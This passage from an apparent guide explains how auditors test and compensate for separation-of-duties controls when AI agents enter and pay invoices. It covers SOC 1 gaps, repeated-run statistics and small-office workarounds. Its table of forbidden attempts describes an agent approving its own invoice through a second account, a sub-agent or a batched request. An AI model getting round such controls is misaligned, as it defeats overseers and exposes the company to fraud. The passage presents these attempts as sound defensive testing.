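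Suppliers of rented accounting software often provide a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the controls that affect customers' financial reporting. KPMG's guide to agentic workflows cautions that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks created by agents built into the software, and that an AI certification generally does not address risks in the customer's own process. KPMG also expects protection to depend more on checks by the customer's staff.

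The period a SOC 1 report covers can create another gap. If the report is for the year to September and the supplier adds an agent in October, the report does not cover that agent's work in the last quarter. When a significant period has passed since the supplier's controls were last tested, the PCAOB tells auditors to ask management what has changed.

Only some of these documents are binding.

| Document | Who must follow it |
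|---|---|
| Section 404 | American public companies, with exemptions from the auditor's report |
| AS 2201 | Auditors who report on those companies' controls |
| COSO's general framework | Nobody by law, but auditors use it if management does |
| COSO's 2026 guidance | Nobody |
| Papers by KPMG, Deloitte and Uniqus Consultech | Nobody, and all three firms sell related services |

Neither section 404 nor AS 2201 lists pairs of steps that different parties must perform. A company could let one agent do two conflicting steps and still pass the audit if its other controls would catch a material error in time.

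### Testing an agent's controls

AS 2201 ranks an auditor's methods from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough, and an agent's own assurance that it follows the separation rule deserves no more weight than a staff member's answer.

She could begin by tracing a few payments from start to finish, which auditors call a walkthrough. For Harlow Print, she would follow the invoice from the mailbox to the bank statement, using the same records as the staff and asking Martin what he checked. She should also work backwards from the bank statement, because a payment that bypassed the gate has no log entry and she would not find it by starting from the log.

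Next, she should test the rules by trying to do what they forbid. She should do this in a test copy of the system, after confirming that it has the same rules and settings as the live one.

| Forbidden attempt | Weakness if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Invoice-agent approves an invoice it entered | The separation rule does not work |
| It approves the invoice through a second account | The system compares account names, not parties |
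| It tells a sub-agent to approve the invoice | The rule ignores delegation |
| Ruth has one agent enter the invoice and another approve it | The rule ignores the person represented |
| The agent sends the entry and the approval together | The system checks one request before recording the other |
| Theo raises the approval limit alone | Nobody has to review changes to the settings |

For each attempt, she should find both a refusal and a log entry recording it.

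If a control depends on a model's judgement, she also has to repeat identical cases. Suppose an agent should refer every changed account number to a person but fails to do so 2 per cent of the time. The chance that *n* independent runs all look correct is

*(1 − 0.02)ⁿ*

The chance of missing the fault is 98 per cent with one run and 60 per cent with 25. She would need 149 runs to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. She should also vary the layout and wording, because repeating an identical case shows only how much the model varies on one document.

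When a rule is written in ordinary code, she can usually test it once, because the same inputs and stored records produce the same result. So moving a separation rule from the prompt to the gate makes it easier to audit as well as harder to break. A program can also search the log for every payment on which one party performed two conflicting steps. At 400 payments a day, the log covers about 100,000 payments a year, far more than anyone could inspect by hand.

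The company should collect other evidence as the work happens. Uniqus Consultech's examples for accounts payable include these:

| Risk | Control | Evidence for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice disappears | Code compares the number received with the number processed each day | The daily counts and explanations of any gaps |
| Someone forges new bank details | An independent check, and a hold before the next payment run | The change and the release from the hold |
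| The company pays twice | Code compares supplier, amount, reference and date | A list of blocked payments |
| A reviewer stops reading | Another person repeats a sample of approvals | The results, including disagreements |

For important judgements, the consultancy also wants reviewers to write down what they expect before reading the agent's reasoning. The auditor can then see whether Martin formed his own view.

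Test results for agents will rarely be perfect. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control may have occasional deviations, and COSO's guidance suggests acceptable ranges of error instead of a simple pass or fail. A range makes sense for how accurately an agent reads invoices, but less so for the ban on approving its own entries. If an agent manages to approve its own entry even once, the agent, or a forger who misleads it, could use the same method again.

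### When an office is too small

AS 2201 recognises that a small company may have too few accounting staff to separate every duty. The auditor then evaluates the company's alternative controls, often called compensating controls. The Missouri Office of Administration requires state agencies to use compensating controls, such as closer auditing and stronger personnel security, when one person performs every role. BDO's list includes independent review, supervisory approval, reconciliation and monitoring for exceptions.

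These measures were designed for staff, and they do not all work equally well for agents.

| Accepted for people | Use with an agent |
|---|---|
| Review or approval by a second person | Works if the reviewer sees the original records and has enough time |
| Reconciliation | Works if another party does it, using the supplier's own statement |
| Monitoring for exceptions | Works well in ordinary code that the agent cannot change |
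| Personnel security, such as background checks | Has no direct equivalent, so the company must test the agent and control changes to it |

The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller tells departments that auditors will examine how they document separation of duties. If a company's AI agents count as a single party, the office's minimum of two sets of eyes should include at least one human.

A compensating control must also be precise enough to catch the errors that matter. Suppose a company pays suppliers $1 million a month and its owner investigates only if the total is more than 5 per cent over budget. An $18,000 fraud adds 1.8 per cent, so she could easily miss it. If only errors above $500,000 would be material, the same review might still be precise enough for the auditor, but the company needs a tighter check to protect its own money.

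An agent can sometimes help a small office separate duties. Suppose Ines owns a shop and employs one bookkeeper, Sam. Sam changes suppliers' bank details, the agent enters invoices and releases approved payments, and Ines approves payments and reconciles the accounts. This avoids all six conflicts listed earlier, provided the agent can pay only what Ines has approved.

If Sam leaves, Ines and the agent cannot avoid every conflict, because it takes three parties to separate changing bank details, entering an invoice and approving it. Ines could take over Sam's work and leave the agent's duties unchanged, which would break only the rule against one party both changing bank details and approving the payment. She has little reason to steal from her own shop, but a forger would need to deceive only her. She should phone the supplier on a number already on file before changing an account, and pay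 an outside accountant to compare her records with suppliers' statements.
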